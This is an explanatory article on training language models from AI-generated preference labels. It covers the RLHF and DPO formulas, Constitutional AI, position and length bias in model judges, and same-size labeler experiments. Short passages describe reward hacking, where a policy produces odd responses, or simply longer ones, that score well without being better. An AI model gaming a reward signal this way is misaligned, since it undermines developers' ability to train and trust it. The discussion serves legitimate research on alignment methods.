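# Same-size AI labelers and self-rewarding loops in preference training

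## What does it mean for a model to be trained on its own judgments?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, developers train it to reproduce good example responses to prompts. In preference training, which comes next, the model learns from judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. People made these judgments at first, but developers now often get them from a language model, which is much cheaper. In some experiments, the model making the judgments is no larger than the one being trained, or is the same model.

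A model that trains on its own judgments writes several responses to a prompt and rates them, and is then updated to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely. In the ordinary procedure, a person does the rating. It isn't obvious why self-rating should help, because the same network produces both the responses and the ratings. If it can't tell a good answer from a bad one, its ratings give the update no information about which responses are better.

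### From a prompt to an update

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second.

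Suppose a developer wants a model that answers in the second way. She begins with SFT on questions paired with human-written answers. Each training step raises the probability of the written answer, weighting every token equally. The result is the supervised baseline, against which later sections measure any gain. It responds like an assistant, but it may still answer "Jacob Zuma" some of the time. More SFT could help, but someone would have to write more ideal answers, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write a perfect one.

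So she asks the supervised baseline the question twice. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the two responses usually differ. In the PRISM example, two different models wrote the responses, but in preference training both commonly come from one model. A labeler marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and the two marked responses form a preference pair. After collecting thousands of these pairs, the developer updates the model to favor the chosen kind of response. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

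### The three formulas

There are two common ways to do the update: with a reward model, which is a separate network that gives any response a numerical score, or without one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes both, and its notation has become standard: $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).

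The reward model learns by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big],\qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between the two scores in a pair. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that one response beats the other. A gap of zero means 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Minimizing the loss pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on gaps, so adding five points to every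 score would change nothing, and a reward score has no absolute meaning.

Next, the policy trains to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the starting point, normally the supervised baseline. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

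$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

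The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores are reliable only near that range. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to produce odd responses that score well but read badly, which researchers call reward hacking. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a set of Google experiments by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), the trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, which may have been a mild case of reward hacking even with a penalty in place. The penalty also helps keep the policy's responses varied.

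Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that, for any given reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

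$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l)\big],\qquad \rho_w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)},\quad \rho_l=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Each fraction compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's. Training raises the first fraction relative to the second, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's raises the implied chance that the chosen response wins only from 50% to about 53%.

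None of these formulas has a term for who made the comparison, so a developer can replace the human labeler with a language model and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. As Liu and colleagues put it, an AI proxy then replaces the probability of a human preference, and the result depends on how well the proxy tracks human judgment and how its biases affect the policy.

### Constitutional AI

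Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) were the first to replace human labels with a model's, though only for harm and not for helpfulness. In *Constitutional AI*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, they wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without collecting any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles. For each pair of responses, they drew one principle at random and asked a "feedback model" which response was less harmful by that standard. This produced 182,831 comparisons. Humans still provided the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, and the researchers trained a single reward model on both sets before reinforcement learning began.

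Bai and colleagues describe their method as "self-improvement" in the paper's abstract, which is a little generous because the model was not judging itself. The feedback model was typically a plain pretrained model, while the policy had already been fine-tuned on revised responses. When the researchers wanted the feedback model to reason in writing before it answered, they switched to an assistant trained on human helpfulness labels. The setup looks close to labeling by a model of equal size, since they checked the calibration of labels from a 52-billion-parameter model and their largest policies were the same size. People still supplied more than two-fifths of the comparisons.

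### How a language model gives a verdict

A model can act as a judge with only a prompt. In the pairwise version that Lee and colleagues used, the prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text in question and two candidate responses, and it ends with words like "Preferred Response=". The researchers then take the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. The result, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is a soft label, which records how strong the preference is. Bai and colleagues did the same with the options (A) and (B), and got much better results from soft labels than from all-or-nothing ones.

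To let the judge reason before choosing, it is prompted twice, first for a rationale and then, with that rationale included, for a choice. The rationale usually indicates which response is better, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0% or 100% even when the case is unclear. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%.

The other option is to score one response at a time. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 and took the average over all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability of each, so that a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a written rubric worth up to five points:

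- one point for a relevant response
- a second for covering a substantial part of the question
- a third for answering its basic elements usefully
- a fourth for a direct, comprehensive and well-organized answer
- a fifth for an expert answer, tailored to the question, with nothing superfluous

The judge writes a short justification, then gives a total score. Because the total varies between attempts, the researchers sampled three scores for each response and averaged them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt then form a preference pair for DPO.

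Scoring responses individually scales better than comparing them in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scores may miss subtle differences that a side-by-side comparison would catch.

### Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge the same pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same slot. Lee and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models and found that the large version picked the same slot on 18% of pairs and the extra-small version on 56%. When the extra-small model picked the same slot both times, it was the second one 99% of the time. This bias is a drawback of using a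 small model to label for another small model.

Newer models' verdicts still depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts failed to reverse when the answers were swapped on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger models aren't always more consistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order when ties weren't allowed changed which summary the judge preferred on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. These studies used different tasks and counting rules, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The split between first and second slots also varies. Among pairs where the judge chose the same slot in both orders, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 794 of 795 for the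 second slot with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 68 of 106 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the two sets of probabilities. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, each response gets 0.9 once and 0.1 once, so both average 0.5 and the pair becomes a tie. Averaging cancels a constant bias toward one position, but it can't recover a preference that the judge never formed. A heavily biased judge therefore produces many labels near 0.5, which teach the policy very little. For evaluation, Zheng and colleagues preferred a stricter rule that counts a win only when a response wins in both orders. Scoring responses one at a time avoids response-order bias, though *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order in which a rubric lists its scores or criteria can also cause position bias.

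Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favor longer responses even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and having GPT-4 add a rephrased copy of each list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. In preference training, this bias is worse than random error because it always favors longer responses, so a policy trained on these judgments can earn better ratings just by writing more. Having the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders does not correct it.

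### Four arrangements

Writers use phrases such as "AI feedback" and "self-improvement" for setups that differ in how the judging model relates to the policy.

| Arrangement | Source of the verdicts | Does it change during training? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger labeler | A bigger model | No | Lee and colleagues: PaLM 2 Large labels for an extra-small policy |
| Same-size labeler | A model with as many parameters as the policy, but a different checkpoint | No | Lee and colleagues: a general instruction-tuned extra-small model labels for one fine-tuned on summaries |
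| Same checkpoint, frozen | An unchanging copy of the starting policy | No | Lee and colleagues: direct scoring in helpful dialogue |
| Judge updated every round | The current policy | Yes | Yuan and colleagues: Llama 2 70B judges its own responses |

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's parameters, so two models of the same size can be different checkpoints with different abilities. When the labeler is larger than the policy, a gain may simply come from the larger model's skill passing to the smaller one. A same-size labeler mostly rules that out, but its separate fine-tuning may still have taught it things the policy lacks. From here on, "strict self-improvement" refers only to training in which the labeler is a frozen copy of the policy's own starting checkpoint. Even then, the judge and policy are identical only at the first step, because training updates the policy but not the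 judge.

In each round of a self-rewarding loop like that of Yuan and colleagues, the model generates responses, judges them and is trained on the resulting pairs. The updated model does both jobs in the next round, so the judge changes along with the generator. An improved judge would supply better pairs, but one that had become biased toward long answers would pass on that bias too.

Developers also choose how to use the verdict to train the policy. The verdict can be used to train a reward model (distilled feedback), serve directly as the reward (direct feedback), or label the preferred response in each pair for DPO.

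### Three benchmarks with AI graders

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three tests of chat ability, each graded by an AI model. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions and reports how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers its responses to baseline responses, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), uses 500 difficult user prompts. A grader such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, once in each order. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 usually scores the responses out of 10.

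The graders have the same weaknesses as the judges used in training. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only how much detail the baseline model was told to give. Its win rate rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible. To correct for length, they fitted a regression that predicts the grader's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recomputed the win rate with the length difference set to zero. After this correction, the same change in requested detail raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

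The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to human voters' ranking on the website Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank models from many different developers, but weaker evidence that it can rank two successive versions of one model, particularly when the later version was trained to score well with a similar judge.

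## Does a labeler no larger than the policy beat supervised fine-tuning?

A labeler the same size as the policy did beat supervised fine-tuning in a direct test by Lee and colleagues. They trained a small summarization model on labels from another model of the same size, and human raters preferred its summaries to the supervised baseline's 68% of the time. The labels were poor, though, and matched human preferences on fewer than two pairs in three. Correcting for length also removes about half of the policy's lead, and the baseline was trained on summaries that weren't very good.

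### The summarization experiment

The policy, the labeler and the reward model all came from PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), the smallest of the three model sizes that Lee and colleagues used. For the supervised baseline, they fine-tuned XS on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of about 123,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries.

The researchers generated the labels with a different XS checkpoint, which had general instruction tuning but no special training in summarization. It compared pairs of summaries from an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons. The prompt explained what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete, and asked for a written rationale before the verdict. To reduce position bias, the researchers averaged the model's soft labels over both orders of each pair. They did not use the dataset's human verdicts to train this reward model.

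The reward model started as a copy of the supervised baseline and learned by minimizing a soft-label version of the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\phi)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the labeler's averaged probability that the first summary is better, and $\Delta_\phi$ is the first summary's score minus the second's. Training on a label of $p=0.5$ moves the two scores toward being equal, while training on $p=0.6$ moves the first score toward being about 0.4 higher than the second.

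The researchers then trained the policy with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes a summary and the reward model scores it. The update makes the summary's tokens more likely if the score is higher than a separate value network predicted, and less likely if it is lower. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the baseline. From each training run, the researchers took four checkpoints with high rewards and had an off-the-shelf language model compare their summaries with the baseline's. They also read a dozen examples before choosing a checkpoint. Some outside judgment thus influenced the choice of final model, but not the reward.

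Finally, human raters ranked summaries of unseen posts, without ties. Three people rated each set.

| Source of the labels | Win rate over the supervised baseline | After length correction | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS (same size) | 68% | 59% | 66.4% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 71% | 59% | 74.2% |
| People | 73% | 61% | 79.3% |

The gap between 68% and 71% has a p-value of 0.07. If the two labelers produced equally good policies, chance alone would give a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so we can't conclude with confidence that the larger labeler helped. The result doesn't show that the two are equal either, and a larger sample of ratings might well have shown a difference.

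Length accounts for much of the lead. Summaries from the policy trained with the large labeler averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and people tend to prefer fuller summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The estimate is 59% for both AI-labeled policies, which cuts the same-size policy's margin over an even split from 18 points to 9.

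The researchers call this correction imperfect because it assumes the regression correctly captures the relation between length and preference. It may also remove too much of the gain. A summary can be longer because it includes an important fact that the baseline left out, and preferring it for that reason is not a bias. Readers can fairly treat 59% as a cautious estimate of the gain and 68% as a generous one.

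### How good were the labels?

On a few thousand summary pairs, Lee and colleagues found that the XS labeler agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The large labeler agreed 78.0% of the time. They cite an estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in this dataset.

Later small models don't do much better at this task. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs from the same summarization task, again in both orders. Agreement with people ranged from 61.0% for Llama 3 8B to 67.4% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Larger models weren't always better, since Llama 3 70B reached 58.1%, less than Llama 3 8B.

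The reward model trained on the XS labels was right on 66.4% of pairs and the XS labeler itself on 62.7%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different test sets. The researchers tested the labeler on a sample of training pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, and the reward model on a separate held-out set.

There is still a hint that the reward model improved on its labels. The figure fell from 78.0% on the first set to 74.2% on the second for the large labeler, but it rose for XS. A difference in difficulty alone should have moved both in the same direction.

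Neither number predicts the final result very well. When Lee and colleagues gave the large labeler a bare prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, the resulting reward model scored 77.9%, compared with 74.2% for the detailed prompt. Yet raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

### Why labels that are often wrong can still help

Suppose that each label is correct with probability $q$, and that the errors are symmetric: they are equally likely whichever response is better, and unrelated to anything else about the pair. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the first response is really better and $-1$ if the second is. The label $\hat{s}$ equals $s$ with probability $q$ and $-s$ otherwise, so its average is

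$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{s}\mid s]=q\,s+(1-q)(-s)=(2q-1)\,s$$

With $q=0.627$, 627 of every 1,000 labels push the reward model the right way and 373 push it the wrong way, for a net of 254 in the right direction. The factor $2q-1$ is therefore 0.254, so the signal is about a quarter as strong as it would be with perfect labels. It keeps the correct sign as long as $q$ is above one half.

A weaker signal needs more data. Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal of 0.254 needs roughly $(1/0.254)^2\approx 15.5$ times as many labels as a perfect signal to stand out equally well. At the large labeler's 78%, the factor is about 3. By this rough measure, 92,000 labels from the XS model are about as useful as 6,000 perfect ones, but a developer who gets labels from a small model can usually make more of them.

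The same arithmetic explains what happens to the reward. If people prefer the first response with probability $p$, symmetric errors change the proportion of labels in its favor to

$$p'=\tfrac12+(2q-1)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

Every probability moves toward one half without crossing it, so given enough data, the reward model ranks responses correctly but understates how much better one is than another. Even when everyone prefers the first response, $p'$ is only 0.627, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.52. The best policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so smaller gaps act much like a larger $\beta$, and the policy moves in the right direction but not as far.

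A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this. Robust DPO, one of the losses that Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, build on, combines the ordinary DPO loss $\ell$ for a pair as labeled with the loss for the same pair reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\epsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

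Here $\epsilon=1-q$ is the error rate, so the denominator is again $2q-1$. Averaged over the errors, the formula equals the loss on perfect labels, but it adds noise. At $\epsilon=0.373$, it multiplies the first loss by 2.47 and subtracts 1.47 times the second, so each wrong label does more damage.

Real errors are rarely uniform, because a judge tends to make more mistakes on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response does little harm. Afzali and colleagues therefore weight each pair by $2\hat{q}-1$, where $\hat{q}$ is the probability the labeler assigns to its choice being right, so near-ties get almost no weight and confident choices get nearly full weight. This works only if the labeler's confidence tracks its accuracy.

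### Errors that don't average out

The calculation above doesn't hold when the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the better summary is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and the labeler gets 75% of those right but only 34% of the pairs where the better summary is shorter. Its overall accuracy is $0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.34=0.627$, the same as before.

But for the second group $2q-1$ is $-0.32$, so those labels push training in the wrong direction on average, and collecting more of them would only reinforce the mistake. A developer can't tell from an agreement rate of 62.7% whether a labeler has harmless random errors or a bias like this one.

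In the summarization experiment, the policy trained on human labels also produced longer output. It averaged 161 characters, almost the same as the policy trained with the large labeler.

Position bias is easier to deal with, because the researchers control the order. Let $d$ measure how far the content of response A favors it, and $b$ the labeler's pull toward the second slot. The probability for A is $\sigma(d+b)$ when A comes second and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes first, so the soft label is

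$$\bar p=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\big]$$

When $d=0$, this gives the tie described earlier, however large the bias. With a slight preference of $d=0.5$ and a strong bias of $b=2$, the two probabilities are 0.92 and 0.18, which average to 0.55. An unbiased labeler would have given 0.62, so the bias cuts the preference's margin over 0.5 by more than half.

This may largely explain how the policy learned anything from such a weak labeler. Suppose that on the 56% of pairs where the XS model picked the same slot twice, its averaged label was right only half the time. To reach 62.7% overall, it must have been right on about 79% of the remaining pairs, since $0.44\times0.79+0.56\times0.5\approx0.627$. (The same calculation gives about 84% for the large labeler's consistent pairs.) The agreement measure counts a label of 0.51 as a full preference, but training on soft labels gives it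 almost no weight. If that assumption holds, the reward model learned mainly from a smaller set of fairly good labels. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy for the two groups separately, and the true split is probably less clean.

Another option is to discard inconsistent pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) judged 382 pairs in both orders, kept only the 307 with the same winner each time, and used them for DPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The same filter would have discarded more than half of the XS model's labels.

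### Why this was not strict self-improvement

The labeler and the policy were different checkpoints, so Lee and colleagues don't count the experiment as strict self-improvement. Some of the policy's gains may have come from the labeler's instruction tuning, which the policy had not received.

The candidate summaries also came from outside the policy. The OpenAI dataset often pairs summaries from two different models, so the reward model learned from a wider range of writing than the policy would have produced alone. The experiment is good evidence that a labeler doesn't need to be larger than the policy, but weaker evidence that a model can improve using only what it already has. The same paper has a separate test of self-improvement on helpful dialogue, in which the starting checkpoint scored responses directly.

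### Was the baseline too weak?

Beating a supervised baseline means less if better supervised training would have done just as well. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that better supervised training would have produced most of the gains reported for AI feedback at the time.

"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations, with responses written by GPT-3.5. It fine-tuned several base models on a tenth of the data, then used the remaining prompts for preference training with DPO. GPT-4 or Claude chose between GPT-3.5's response and the fine-tuned model's. This preference training often raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten percentage points over supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 responses.

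Then they had GPT-4 write the example responses too. SFT on those responses matched or beat the earlier pipeline for every base model, and adding GPT-4's feedback brought little or no further gain. The result was similar with Claude. This is striking because the critic and the final evaluator were the same model with the same prompt, which should have favored preference training.

A toy problem in the paper suggests why. Among 100 possible actions, the teacher's rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but only by reinforcing actions the student already takes. Those are rarely as good as the teacher's, so copying the teacher works better.

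Much of this doesn't apply to the XS experiment. The labeler there was no larger than the policy, so the gain can't have come from a far more capable critic making up for a weak teacher. Copying the critic also looks less attractive when it writes no better than the student. In the toy problem, the student would gain nothing by imitating a teacher at its own level, but comparisons could still pick out the better half of the student's attempts.

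The point about weak example responses does apply here. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who write responses at scale may not have the time, knowledge or incentive to write good ones, and that this may be why preference training on human feedback so reliably beats SFT. The Reddit summaries used to train the supervised baseline fit that description. Lee and colleagues found that raters preferred summaries from the small policy trained with the large labeler to the original human ones 79% of the time.

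The 68% therefore shows that same-size labels improve on SFT with mediocre examples. One could test whether they also improve on SFT with good examples by fine-tuning XS on summaries written by the instruction-tuned XS labeler, then checking whether training on that labeler's preferences improves the model further. Lee and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would also help separate the value of the labels from the value of the labeler's instruction tuning.

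Some later evidence suggests that preference training can help without a stronger critic or better examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter policy, which had already been through SFT, on pairs of responses from two smaller Qwen models, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 1.5 billion. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better, which matched GPT-4o's verdict on 80.5% of pairs. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's, except on AlpacaEval 2. On this account, training works because one response is reliably better than the other, even if both are worse than the policy's own. The labels still rely on outside information, however, because the developer knows which model is larger.

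### A less favorable case, and newer tests

Same-size labels can also do badly. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used base LLaMA-7B, with no instruction tuning, as both labeler and starting policy. It compared ordinary AI labeling with its own method, which prompts the model once for a good response and once for a bad one (for example, by describing the assistant as harmless or harmful), then marks the first as chosen without using a judge.

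Human raters compared this contrastive method with three alternatives. The two average ratings in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The table gives the rating of each alternative.

| Alternative | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the same prompts | Helpfulness on advice prompts | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 3.56 | 3.70 | 2.48 | 2.98 |
| Preference training on LLaMA-7B's labels | 3.38 | 4.36 | 3.12 | 3.03 |
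| SFT on responses to the "good" prompt | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.27 | 3.33 |

Raters didn't compare the three alternatives with one another, so this evidence is indirect. Still, SFT on the model's own prompted responses did better against the common opponent than same-size labeling did in three of the four columns. The labels don't seem to have helped with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the pairs as much as to the labeler. Two responses to the same prompt from the same model are often about equally good, so the labeler's errors outweigh the small difference between them. In one example, both responses went along with an unethical request, yet LLaMA-7B gave them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. When a 30-billion-parameter model supplied the data for both methods, ordinary labeling did nearly as well as the other method. The small instruction-tuned labeler in the PaLM 2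 experiment, which compared varied pairs, had an easier task than a raw 7B model comparing near-duplicates.

The base model may matter too. Sharma and colleagues found that a Llama 7B model gained little even from GPT-4's feedback. Training Llama on pairs of Mistral 7B's responses raised its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral reached 68.5% when trained on pairs of Llama's responses and 71.1% when trained on pairs of its own.

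Close replications of the same-size experiment are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. Several recent experiments use labelers smaller than the policy, but first train them on human preferences. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) introduced this approach with labelers as small as 125 million parameters. Afzali and colleagues extended it with their confidence weights, training labelers on 30% of a human-labeled dataset and then using them to label the rest for policies more than ten times the labelers' size.

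Training on only the 30% of pairs where the labeler was most confident gave better policies than training on all of its labels or on human labels for the whole set. A separate reward model graded the policies, and the results come from single runs. These experiments show that a small labeler can work well, but this one had already learned human preferences from people, whereas an XS labeler had only a prompt.

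He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B using labels from the 72-billion-parameter version, so they did not test a same-size labeler. They had nearly everything they needed to do so, including a measurement of how well the instruction-tuned 7B model agrees with people on summaries (65.7%).

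## Should the labeler score responses directly or train a reward model first?

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches once with labelers of equal size. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with direct scoring to those from the reward-model policy 60% of the time. But the two training runs also differed in other ways, and later experiments suggest that how a developer asks the labeler for judgments can matter as much as whether she trains a reward model on them.

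### The two routes, step by step

In the distilled route, the labeler finishes its work before reinforcement learning begins, and only the reward model scores the policy's new responses.

The direct route needs no preference pairs. Each time the policy writes a response during training, the developer inserts it into a scoring prompt. For summaries, the prompt asked for a score from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect") and ended with "SCORE:". Lee and colleagues didn't have the labeler write anything. They used the probability-weighted mean described earlier, with the ten probabilities rescaled to add up to one:

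$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the labeler puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores of 6, 7 and 8. The mean is $1.2+3.5+2.4=7.1$. The researchers don't give a formula for rescaling this to between −1 and 1, but the linear version would be

$$r=\frac{2(s-1)}{9}-1$$

which turns 7.1 into about 0.36. If another response gets probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same scores, its mean is 6.9 and its reward about 0.31. A developer who kept only the most likely score would give both responses a 7 and lose the difference.

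From there, training proceeds as before, with the direct score in place of the reward model's.

### Results on summaries

Both runs used the instruction-tuned XS labeler from the same-size experiment.

| Comparison | Win rate | After length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback against the supervised baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled same-size feedback against the supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |
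| Direct against distilled | 60% | 56% |

The difference between 74% and 68% is statistically significant, and so is the 60% result. Length doesn't explain the gap between the policies, since correcting for it lowers each policy's win rate against the baseline by nine points. The corrected figures are also consistent with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 65% and 59% against the same opponent imply a head-to-head rate of 56%.

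The significance tests account for random variation in the ratings but not in training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same summarization task three times with a standard reward-model recipe, and the win rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If Lee and colleagues' runs varied as much, two equally good methods would differ by six points or more about one time in nine. That is probably too pessimistic, because Ackermann and colleagues also changed the supervised baseline and the preference data between runs, but one run per method is still weak evidence.

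### The helpfulness run

Lee and colleagues also tried direct feedback on helpful dialogue. The policy started as the instruction-tuned XS model, and the same checkpoint scored the policy's responses for helpfulness and honesty. After training, raters preferred the new policy to the starting one 66% of the time. This is the paper's only case of strict self-improvement.

On the same task, a reward model trained on the large labeler's preferences gave 63%, and one trained on human preferences gave 64%. So the small model's own scores did about as well as much more expensive feedback. But the researchers didn't train a reward model on the XS model's labels for this task, so the run can't show whether direct scoring beats distillation here.

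They also give no length-corrected figure for the 66%. For the 63% policy, the correction removed only two points, versus twelve for the equivalent summarization policy, so length may matter less in dialogue. The self-improvement was strict only with respect to the labeler, since people still wrote the scoring prompt and the conversations came from an existing dataset.

### Does the reward model go stale?

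Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring works better because it skips the distillation step, which may lose information, and avoids a "stale" reward model. A reward model goes stale because it learns from responses written before reinforcement learning starts. As the policy changes, its responses look less like that training data, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

Ackermann and colleagues make this argument precise. A reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so training finds the parameters that fit best on the responses in its dataset. Different parameters would fit best on the current policy's responses, and collecting more of the old data doesn't fix that. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs with a weight on each:

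$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

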